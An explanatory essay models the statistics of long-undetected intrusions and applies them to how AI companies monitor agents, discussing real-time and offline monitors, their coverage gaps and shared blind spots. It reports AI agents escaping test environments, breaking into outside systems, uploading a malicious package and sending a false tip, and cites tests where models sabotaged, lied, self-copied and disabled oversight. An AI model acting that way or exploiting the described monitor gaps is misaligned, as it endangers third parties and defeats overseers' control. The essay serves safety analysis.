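# Heavy-tailed dwell times and what intrusion data implies for monitoring AI agents

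## What dwell time measures and what a heavy tail is

Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion into a computer system and its detection. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates breaches, reports dwell times each year. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days. The same report gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a concealed way back into a network) that suspected Chinese spies install on equipment that cannot run ordinary security software.

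The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14 days is a median over all of Mandiant's cases and the 393 days is a mean over a single espionage campaign. Still, suppose that out of 100 intrusions, 95 lasted 14 days each and five lasted 393. The short ones would add up to 1,330 undetected days and the long ones to 1,965, so five cases would account for about 60% of the undetected time. The median would still be 14 days, so someone who knew only the median couldn't tell that a few long intrusions made up most of the total.

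The same arithmetic may matter for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to act over many steps. AI companies increasingly rely on agents for internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the concern that an agent whose aims differ from its developer's could use the access this work gives it for sabotage. If agents cause harm, would most of it come from a few episodes that went unnoticed for a long time?

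An episode here is one continuous course of unauthorised or harmful activity. The culprit may be an outside intruder, an AI agent or an insider, meaning someone who does harm with access an organisation legitimately gave them. Dwell time is the usual measure of how long an episode lasted when the culprit is an intruder or insider. For an AI agent that may run for an hour and then stop, the question of how long the episode lasted has two quite different answers.

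### Active time and detection lag

Active time is how long the harmful activity goes on, whether or not anyone has noticed. Detection lag is the time from a harmful act to when someone responsible notices it, even if the activity ended earlier.

The distinction between active time and detection lag hardly matters when the intruder is still inside as the defenders find the break-in. If a spy enters a company's network on 1 March and copies its email every night until the security team finds the backdoor on 1 September, the active time, the detection lag (counted from the first theft) and the dwell time are all six months.

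Even among intruders the match is imperfect. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), the first-hand account of the 393-day average, describes several cases in which the attackers had already deleted the backdoor and investigators found it only in old backups of the machines. Investigators also recovered one sample with a built-in timer that kept it silent until a set date months ahead, and dwell time includes all of those silent months.

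With AI agents, the gap between active time and detection lag can be very large. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer system during a cybersecurity test. The run ended when the model used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In August, Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts (stored records of what an agent saw, reasoned and did) that an earlier search had missed, and only then found the break-in. The computing budget capped the active time, but the detection lag was at least six months.

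Harmful activity can also stop before anyone responsible notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which another model, Claude Mythos 5, mistook the real internet for a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. The detection lag continued, because neither Anthropic nor the partner firm that built the test knew that the test machines had internet access until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

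The detection lag ends on the day someone responsible notices the incident, which is earlier than the day a report of it is published. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had on 18 July sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The interval from July to October is therefore an upper limit on the lag.

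All these quantities are subject to censoring, which means that some information about durations is missing. An undiscovered episode has no end date, and one found very late may have no known start date. Yoder and colleagues often had this second problem because the intrusions had lasted longer than the victims kept logs. Both gaps mainly affect the longest cases.

### Median, mean, survival function and hazard rate

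T is the length of an episode in days. The median is the length that half of all episodes exceed. The mean is the total length of all episodes divided by their number. If the longest intrusion in a sample lasted 4,000 days instead of 400, the median stays the same and the mean rises. Total undetected time equals the mean multiplied by the number of episodes, so anyone interested in the total needs the mean.

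The survival function S(t) is the proportion of episodes that last longer than t days. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and with a 14-day median it passes through one half at t = 14. The mean equals the area under this curve:

mean = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

A curve that plunges early and then runs along just above zero for years can therefore have a short median and a long mean.

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per day that an episode comes to light, given that it has not done so yet. If 200 intrusions are still undetected on the morning of day 30 and defenders find ten of them that day, the hazard rate on day 30 is 5%. In symbols, with f(t) for the probability density of T,

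h(t) = f(t) / S(t), and S(t) = exp(−∫₀^t h(u) du)

The tail depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. If the rate stays constant, the survival function S(t) is an exponential curve, and very long episodes are so rare that they have little effect. If the rate keeps falling towards zero, long episodes are much more common than under an exponential. A distribution has a heavy tail when its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ct)·S(t) grows without limit for every c > 0.

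The hazard rate may fall because intruders make most of their noise early, while breaking in and exploring, and then settle down. But it can also fall without any intruder getting better at hiding. Suppose 90% of intrusions are clumsy, with a constant 10% chance of detection each day, and 10% are skilled, with a constant 0.2% chance. On the first day the rate for the whole group is about 9%. By day 60 the defenders have found nearly all the clumsy intruders, so those who remain are mostly skilled and the group's rate has dropped to about 0.4%. The median dwell time in this mixture is 8 days and the mean is 59. The mixture is not technically heavy-tailed, because in the long run it declines exponentially at the skilled intruders' slow rate. But over a year or two of real data, it would be hard to tell apart from a heavy-tailed distribution.

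### Three distributions with the same median

How much can the tail matter when the median is fixed? The three distributions below all have a median of 14 days. They are invented for illustration, and none is fitted to data. For each, the tail share is the part of total undetected time that comes from the longest 5% of episodes. (The same term serves for the part of total harm that comes from them.)

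The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate λ:

S(t) = e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / 14 ≈ 0.0495 per day

mean = 1/λ ≈ 20 days

tail share = 0.05 × (1 − ln 0.05) ≈ 20%

In the lognormal distribution the logarithm of T follows the familiar bell curve, and σ sets how widely the logarithms spread. With σ = 2, an episode one standard deviation above the median lasts about seven times as long as the median. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and 1.645 is the point below which 95% of that curve lies:

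S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/14) / σ)

mean = 14 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 103 days

tail share = Φ(σ − 1.645) ≈ 64%

The power law has a minimum length t₀, and beyond it the survival function falls as a fixed power of time. That power, α, is the tail index. The lower it is, the more the extremes dominate the total. With α = 1.2 and a 14-day median, t₀ comes to about 7.9 days:

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α for t ≥ t₀

mean = α·t₀ / (α − 1) ≈ 47 days

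tail share = 0.05^(1 − 1/α) ≈ 61%

| | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Power law, tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Mean | 20 days | 103 days | 47 days |
| Length that 5% of episodes exceed | 61 days | 376 days | 95 days |
| Tail share | 20% | 64% | 61% |
| Episodes longer than a year | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 19 | 1 in 100 |
| Hazard rate on day 14 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
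| Hazard rate on day 365 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An organisation whose intrusions followed the exponential distribution could more or less ignore the possibility of a year-long case. One with the same median dwell time whose intrusions followed the lognormal should expect one in every 19 to last that long.

The power law is the usual textbook example of an extreme tail, and its survival curve eventually falls more slowly than the lognormal's. With these parameters, though, the power law's curve rises above the lognormal's only after about a century, so the lognormal produces more long episodes at any duration that could matter in practice. How widely the durations spread may matter more than which distribution family a dataset belongs to.

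Distributions labeled "heavy-tailed" can also differ widely in their means and tail shares. Halving the lognormal's σ to 1 while keeping the 14-day median lowers the mean to 23 days and the tail share to 26%, not far above the exponential's. Raising the power law's tail index from 1.2 to 2 cuts the tail share from 61% to 22%, while lowering it to 1.1 increases the share to 76%. At an index of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the sample average never converges as the sample grows. At 1.2 the mean is finite but the variance is still infinite, and the average of a few dozen cases will usually be too low because most samples of that size miss the rare, extremely long dwell times that raise the true mean.

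The distributions also give different expected remaining times for an intrusion that is already under way. Under the exponential, the expected remaining time is 20 days, whether the intrusion began this morning or 100 days ago. Under the power law with tail index 1.2, it is five times the time already elapsed, so an intrusion that has lasted 100 days will last another 500 on average. A small share of very long intrusions raises that average, and half of the intrusions that reach 100 days would end within another 78.

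### How companies monitor AI agents

For AI agents, the hazard rate depends largely on who reviews their actions and when. Companies have two basic methods. Real-time monitoring checks an action before or while it takes effect, so that the monitor can stop it. Offline monitoring reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. In a risk report, Anthropic divides its safeguards in much the same way, into "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring".

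After its models' break-ins, Anthropic built a system that uses the real-time method. An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a web page and so on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program trained to sort inputs into categories) that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a human. If the classifier works, the active time of the episode is close to zero.

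Offline monitoring has more stages. As GovAI describes it, separate AI models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge what was flagged and decide how to respond. Filters between the two stages can discard flagged transcripts, so a person may never see a harmful act that a monitor caught. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that reading all traffic with the most capable monitors is very costly, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and keep the strong ones for riskier work. Some traffic may not be monitored at all. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

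Real-time monitoring can shorten active time. Offline monitoring shortens detection lag, but it shortens active time only when the episode is still under way when the review happens. If an agent does its damage in an hour and the review takes place the next morning, the review is too late to prevent it, a limitation that Charnock and colleagues also point out. A quick review can still help afterward, for instance by revealing that stolen passwords need changing.

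Offline monitoring could also produce a heavy tail. Suppose a monitor reads each transcript once, the day after the run, and catches 80% of harmful ones. The median detection lag is then one day. The other 20% go into storage, where their hazard rate of detection is close to zero unless someone has a reason to read them again. Anthropic reviewed its old evaluation transcripts in July because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in by its own models. GovAI asks companies to publish the time lag between an attack and its detection. If detection lags have such a tail, the median alone would not be enough.

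### What the three views disagree about

The longest intrusions' share of total dwell time may differ from their share of total harm. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, divides attackers into criminal groups that aim for immediate impact, and espionage groups and insiders who aim to stay as long as possible. A criminal can do serious harm in a short intrusion, for example by wrecking a company's backups on the first afternoon.

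Even when dwell times are heavy-tailed, harm can be spread fairly evenly across episodes, depending on how it grows with an episode's length. Suppose an episode of length T does harm proportional to T^β. If β = 1, harm accumulates at a constant rate, and the longest 5% of episodes account for the same share of harm as of total time, which is 61% for the power law above and 64% for the lognormal. If β = 0, every episode does the same harm regardless of length, so the longest 5% cause 5% of it. If β = ½, an episode must last four times as long to do twice the harm, and the longest 5% cause 17% of the harm for the power law and 26% for the lognormal.

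Whether a few long-undetected episodes would cause most of the harm from AI agents thus depends on how heavy the tail of their durations is and how fast harm grows with duration. It also depends on which duration is used for T, since active time and detection lag differ so much for a short AI run. Those who expect rare, long-undetected episodes to dominate assume that agents will have a heavy tail, much as human intruders do, and that harm keeps growing while nobody notices. Those who think speed matters more can accept that the tail is heavy but put β near zero, because an agent that works much faster than a person may finish its damage before any reviewer looks. A third group doubts that the tail is heavy for AI agents. A developer can store a transcript of everything its agent does, and no employer has such a record of its staff, so it should be harder for an agent than for a person to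 stay hidden for years.

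## The view that rare, long-undetected episodes cause most of the harm

The argument for this view is that detection removes the easiest cases first, so the episodes that remain are mostly hard to detect. Patient intruders also work where nobody is watching, which makes them even harder to detect. The longer they stay, the more access they gain and the more damage they do. If all of this also holds for AI agents, a developer could catch nearly every harmful agent within days and still suffer most of its losses from the few it missed.

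### Detection removes the easy cases first

Over the century or so before 1985, finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, point out that this could have happened even while prospectors' skills improved, simply because they probably found the largest and most accessible fields first. The hazard rate for the earlier mixture of clumsy and skilled intruders fell for the same reason.

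The same effect appeared in aircraft failure records. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Frank Proschan studied the times between failures on several aeroplanes. A constant failure rate fitted the data for each plane. When Proschan pooled the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall with time, and a statistical test showed that a pattern this marked had less than a 1 in 100 chance of occurring if all the planes had shared one constant rate. The rate seemed to fall because some planes had been less reliable than others all along, not because the planes were becoming more reliable.

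Dwell times alone can't show whether individual intruders became quieter or defenders had already caught the noisy ones, because defenders detect each intrusion only once. Proschan could separate the equivalent explanations for plane failures because each plane failed many times.

### From varying detection rates to a power law

The distribution of dwell times can have a true power-law tail if detection rates vary over a continuous range, but a mixture of two rates only resembles a heavy-tailed distribution.

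Suppose each episode has its own hazard rate λ, which stays constant for as long as the episode lasts. An episode with rate λ is still undetected after t days with probability e^(−λt). The rates vary between episodes according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities:

g(λ) = θ^k λ^(k−1) e^(−θλ) / Γ(k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ is a number of days, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is k/θ. The lower k is, the more the rates vary relative to that average.

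To get the survival function for all episodes together, average e^(−λt) over the possible rates:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = (θ^k / Γ(k)) ∫₀^∞ λ^(k−1) e^(−(θ+t)λ) dλ

The last integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma function, and it equals Γ(k)/(θ+t)^k. The Γ(k) cancels, which leaves

S(t) = (θ/(θ+t))^k

Once t is much larger than θ, this is close to (θ/t)^k, a power law with tail index k. The hazard rate for the whole group is

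h(t) = k/(θ+t)

This rate falls towards zero even though each episode's own rate stays constant. The episodes that remain undetected after t days still have gamma-distributed rates, but with θ+t in place of θ, so their average rate is lower.

With k = 1.2 and the same 14-day median as before, θ is about 17.9 days. The group's hazard rate falls from 6.7% per day at the start to 0.3% per day after a year. The mean is 90 days, one episode in 39 lasts longer than a year, and the longest 5% of episodes account for 72% of all undetected time.

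*Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) proves that the result mostly doesn't depend on the gamma distribution, which was chosen for convenience rather than observed. In the long run, the group's hazard rate depends only on how common individual rates very close to zero are. If the density of individual rates λ is proportional to λ^α near zero, the group's hazard rate at time t approaches (α+1)/t, and the tail index is α+1. The rest of the distribution affects the median but not the far tail.

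But if every episode has at least some minimum chance of detection each day, Finkelstein and Esaulova show that the group's hazard rate settles at that minimum, and the far tail is exponential. In the example above, adding even a 0.1% daily chance of detection to every episode reduces the mean from 90 days to 44, while the median barely changes. So the argument holds only if there are some episodes that defenders have almost no chance of finding.

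### An example with two types of episode

A few long episodes can account for most undetected time even if dwell times don't follow a true power law. Suppose 95% of episodes are noisy and last an average of 10 days, while 5% are quiet and last an average of 400, with a constant hazard rate for each type. Per 100 episodes, the noisy ones contribute 950 undetected days and the quiet ones 2,000. The median episode lasts about 7.5 days, but the quiet 5% account for 68% of all undetected time.

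| Days since the start | Episodes still undetected | Quiet episodes among them | Hazard rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 9.5% per day |
| 30 | 9% | 50% | 5.2% per day |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | 0.8% per day |
| 365 | 2% | nearly 100% | 0.25% per day |

The median can also be a misleading measure of progress. If defenders halve the average length of the noisy episodes, the median falls from 7.5 days to 3.7, but total undetected time falls by only 16%. If they halve the average length of the quiet episodes instead, total undetected time falls by 34% and the median hardly changes.

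### Patient intruders and places nobody watches

An intruder who wants to stay can bring the detection rate close to zero by working from devices that are rarely monitored. Espionage intrusions typically last much longer than criminal ones, and Kutscher reports that espionage groups target routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home, because these devices usually lack the monitoring software used on laptops and servers. From there the groups can copy data and passwords from passing traffic without entering the machines that defenders monitor.

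Evidence of a break-in also disappears over time. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so defenders who search their logs can find a recent break-in but not one that began before the oldest remaining entry.

The stolen passwords matter for the last part of the argument, that damage builds up, because an intruder can use them to open more systems, each of which may yield more passwords. If an intruder gains access to new systems at a steady pace and every system leaks data at the same constant rate, total damage grows with the square of the time undetected (β = 2 in the notation of the previous section). In the two-type example, the quiet 5% of episodes would then cause 99% of the harm, compared with 68% when β = 1 and 25% when β = ½.

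A high β also makes harm heavier-tailed than duration. If durations have tail index k and harm grows as T^β, harm has tail index k/β. With k = 1.2, any β of 1.2 or more makes that index 1 or less, and the expected harm per episode is infinite. Real losses are bounded, since an intruder can't steal more than the organisation has, but even with that ceiling, an average over past episodes would be a poor guide to future losses.

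The assumption that damage keeps growing is easier to doubt than the argument about detection rates. It holds for a spy who reads every new cable, but a thief who copies one database on the first night may do no further significant damage over the next year.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents resemble insiders more than outside intruders, because their developers or employers give them access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposed borrowing ideas from personnel security, the practice of managing the risks posed by trusted staff, and criticized how little contact there was between the two fields.

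Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make the comparison most directly, in a policy memorandum titled *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They write for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Addressing the US government and its contractors, they argue that anyone who deploys AI models in high-stakes settings should treat the models as potential insider risks.

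Under the usual American definition, an insider risk requires authorised access and actions that could harm national security, whether or not the insider means harm. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. The US Department of War runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. The harmful actions they list include sabotage, blackmail, leaking information and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere, all of which researchers have seen in tests. Models in tests have also secretly obtained extra permissions, lied about their actions and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues also count mistakes, such as an accidental release of secret documents. They warn that lying and interference with oversight could delay detection, and note that some human insiders concealed their actions "for decades".

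Existing insider-risk programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI models at all. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap could make the risk from models higher than the risk from staff. They recommend that agencies:

- test models adversarially in the specific setting where they will work;
- monitor them continuously, so that harmful attempts are reported and blocked promptly;
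- add controls that would prevent harm even from a model that got past both the tests and the monitoring.

They also want rules that specify which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and how an agency should then contain the model, revoke its permissions and review the case.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is plausible for the kinds of harm a model could do, but much less clear for how long the harm would last. Their evidence of concealment lasting decades comes from humans. Their evidence about models comes mainly from controlled tests, and they acknowledge that behaviour in such tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use.

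*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will learn to avoid detection better than humans do because they can take in more information and spot more patterns in it. If this forecast is right, more episodes would have detection rates near zero, which is the condition for a heavy tail.

Some also argue that the slowest attacks involving agents are the worst. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and classifies threats by the part of the system they affect and how long they take to develop. In one example, an agent reads a malicious document during an ordinary web search and stores part of it in long-term memory. Weeks later, that memory changes what the agent does on an unrelated task, and neither event looks abnormal. Harm can also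 come from a series of actions that are each authorised.

Chu concludes that the highest-impact threats are the slowest, and that none of the surveyed benchmarks tests for attacks that build up across sessions. This supports the view only modestly, because the survey covers published research rather than recorded losses, and many of its threats involve an outsider manipulating an agent rather than an agent with harmful aims of its own.

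### Copies of one model and shared blind spots

Pistillo and colleagues don't discuss how the durations of AI episodes would be distributed, or whether many copies of a model could go undetected together. Claims about either are inferences from the insider comparison. If many copies could go undetected together, that would be a reason to expect long episodes even when each agent runs only briefly.

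A thousand copies of one model have much the same dispositions, unlike a thousand employees, though the copies' tasks and instructions vary. If one copy tends to weaken safety tests when it has the chance, others in a similar position probably will too. The same monitor may also read all their transcripts, so if it misses a behaviour in one, it may miss it in the rest.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs, and ten copies do the same harmful thing one after another. If each run has an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor, all ten get past it about once in ten million times. If the monitor instead always catches 80% of the *kinds* of harmful behaviour and never catches the other 20%, all ten get past it 20% of the time. A test on a random sample of harmful runs would give the monitor the same score in both cases.

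If a monitor has a complete blind spot, the hazard rate of detection falls to zero after a single miss. Copies of an agent can then continue the harm for months, even if none of them runs for more than an hour. If the copies build on each other's work, for example through shared files, their runs form one long episode with a long active time. Otherwise, their runs are many short episodes, each with a long detection lag.

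How often real monitors fail in this all-or-nothing way is an empirical question. Different prompts may lead copies of a model to act differently enough that a monitor catches some of them. Shared dispositions can also help defenders, because once they notice one case, they know what to search for in the other transcripts.

### Accidental errors

One objection is that much of the harm from AI agents may be accidental. An agent that misreads an instruction and corrupts a database isn't trying to hide, and it has no reason to prefer unmonitored systems. Heavy-tailed dwell times may therefore be typical of espionage but not of accidents.

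However, the gamma derivation does not depend on intent. It requires only that detection rates vary and sometimes come close to zero, which can also be true of accidental errors. *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (Littlewood, 1981) builds a model of software faults on this idea. Programmers tend to find and fix the faults that cause the most failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

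Software bugs are a large sample of mistakes that nobody tried to hide. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) traced about 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, which runs most servers and Android phones. The median time from a bug's introduction to its repair was 0.7 years and the mean was 2.1. Of these bugs, 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten, so the 13.5% account for at least 42% of the total time that bugs went unrepaired. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations coincide in the wrong way, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory leak went unrepaired for 19 years, although running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes reproduced it.

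Qu could trace only the roughly 28% of fixes whose authors had recorded which change introduced the bug, and the data can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. Not all software flaws show such a long tail. For example, the lifetimes of publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities in large open-source projects are close to exponential for all but the longest few percent. Differences in how easy errors are to notice can produce a heavy tail even when nobody is trying to hide them, but how heavy it is depends on how many errors are almost impossible to notice.

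The objection is stronger for harm. Littlewood's long-lived faults escape notice because they rarely cause failures. Suppose people discover an error only through the damage it does, and every dollar of damage has the same small chance of alerting someone. An error that does a tenth as much damage per day will then last ten times as long on average and do the same expected total damage. Undetected time would be heavy-tailed, but the quiet 5% of episodes in the two-type example would cause only 5% of the expected harm.

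That reasoning fails when damage has no obvious signs. If an agent, intentionally or not, leaks confidential files or introduces a subtle flaw into safety research, the harm can grow for months without anyone having a reason to look.

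## The view that speed matters more than time undetected

Some of the worst attacks on companies do their damage before a search for hidden intruders could help. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, so they eventually have to reveal themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers. The victim's own staff noticed first in 41%, and other outsiders told the victim in the rest.

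If AI agents do their worst damage within minutes or hours, even a very heavy tail of undetected time could matter little. A company would gain more from stopping a harmful action in its first minute than from discovering it after a week instead of a year.

### Ransomware and the 22-second hand-off

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. These attacks lower the median dwell time because the attackers reveal themselves so soon. Victims used to rely on backups to recover their encrypted data, but ransomware groups now try to destroy the backups first. In one case, the attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage and dozens of local backups.

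Criminal groups often divide the work. One group gets into a network, for example through a fake browser update, and a second group uses that access for theft or ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's break-in and the hand-off to the second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. Hand-offs of this kind appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022.

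The 22 seconds are the time until the second group has access, not the time until it does damage, and it may not use that access straight away. In one 2025 case, the second group's first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection, and the group went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. Seventy minutes is enough for a security team that treats minor malware alerts as urgent, as Mandiant recommends, but not for one that clears them at the end of the day.

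A simple model shows how much the first hours can matter. Suppose the damage done by time t is

D(t) = M × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where M is the most damage the attack could do and τ sets how quickly it gets there. If defenders stop the attack after a delay d, they prevent a fraction e^(−d/τ) of the damage. With τ at one hour, stopping it after 30 seconds prevents 99% of the damage, after 30 minutes 61%, and after eight hours 0.03%. Reducing the delay from 14 days to one day achieves practically nothing. Reducing it from an hour to five minutes raises the share prevented from 37% to 92%.

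### Agents that act faster than people can read

AI agents could have a very small τ because they work quickly and more of their work now changes things directly. In Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rises from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The paper also mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026. That exposure and the hour that Claude Mythos 5's malicious package spent online were both very short by the standards of human intruders, but either was long enough for someone to copy data or install a package.

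People can't read everything agents do, either. OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Even 20 million runs would be about 130,000 a day. At five minutes per run, reading each day's runs would take about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts, so in practice another AI model has to read them first.

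The fullest argument for checking agents as they act is Partnership on AI's 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and the report's contributors include OpenAI and Microsoft staff. The Partnership defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that halts the agent or calls in a person when it detects an anomaly. It argues that an agent can do harm directly, by mistakenly making a payment or deleting a record, whereas a chatbot's mistake does harm only if someone acts on it.

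The contributors want the degree of monitoring to depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible those actions are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do.

| | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to personal or financial data; changes to critical code | Scheduling; summarising documents |
| Reversibility | Payments; deleting or overwriting data; sending messages | Work in a sandbox (an isolated environment) |
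| Affordances | Free choice and combination of tools; memory that lasts across sessions | Predefined tools and workflows |

For agents that need the most monitoring, the Partnership recommends layers of checks before an action, during it, and across a series of steps. It concedes that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned system could overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss critical failures.

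The strongest argument for speed is that some actions can't be reversed. A company can't take back a payment or a leaked file by finding out about it later. But whether an action can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices it. A programmer can undo an agent's change to code in seconds on the day it happens. If the change weakens a safety test and nobody notices for a year, the company may by then have released several models relying on that test.

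### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that worked quickly, but only after a session ended. Within 30 minutes, it assigned suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level and alerted human reviewers. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and received the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call and its result. OpenAI said that the monitor missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, because that traffic fell outside its coverage. Over five months, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

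The 30-minute delay began only when the session ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review could come almost six and a half hours later. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the monitor more valuable for security, and that the company might eventually be able to check actions before they happened.

In April, OpenAI released a check of that kind for its coding agent, Codex. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, and a second agent approves or refuses any action that would cross the boundary. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops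 to ask the user after the other three. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than if the user had to approve each crossing. This saves a great deal of time, but the safety of the 93% of actions that nobody reviews depends on the sandbox.

That summer, OpenAI's monitoring turned out to have larger gaps than the March figure suggested. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing models. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate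 that the monitor's scope included 75% to 94% of the activity of agents built on the company's strongest models, and 99.2% of the activity of internal Codex agents. If the Codex figure counts the same traffic as the March one, the share outside coverage was at least eight times what OpenAI had stated.

In August, OpenAI announced a system that starts work much earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. The classifiers pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes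 that the alarm is false.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. By October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) had described four automated stages that come before the human response. OpenAI said the purpose was to let responders intervene before incidents escalate.

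This system's classifiers run continuously, but after a serious alert, people still have to decide whether to pause. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the teams take another 30 to decide, an agent could continue for an hour after the system first flags a concern. In the model above, with τ at one hour, nearly two thirds of the damage would be done by then.

### What a fast check misses

An automatic check that blocks actions would avoid that wait, but it can stop only what it recognises. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them, taking only microseconds per step. Over 2,823 runs, the best of them caught 71% of failures with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%. The failures included looping, drifting from the goal and making up results, none of which requires an agent to hide anything, yet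 the monitor still missed 29%. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be hard to manage at OpenAI's scale, since 130,000 harmless runs a day would produce 6,500 false alarms.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running the heavier analysis only on what a lighter check flagged. But the heavier analysis then never examines episodes that the lighter check misses.

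The number of alerts doesn't show how many episodes a monitor missed. In March, OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, along with others. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches harm that is hard to notice. OpenAI also said that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considered the test easier than real use in several ways.

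If a monitor catches all of 300 independent attacks planted in a test, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks). The test gives no such limit for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

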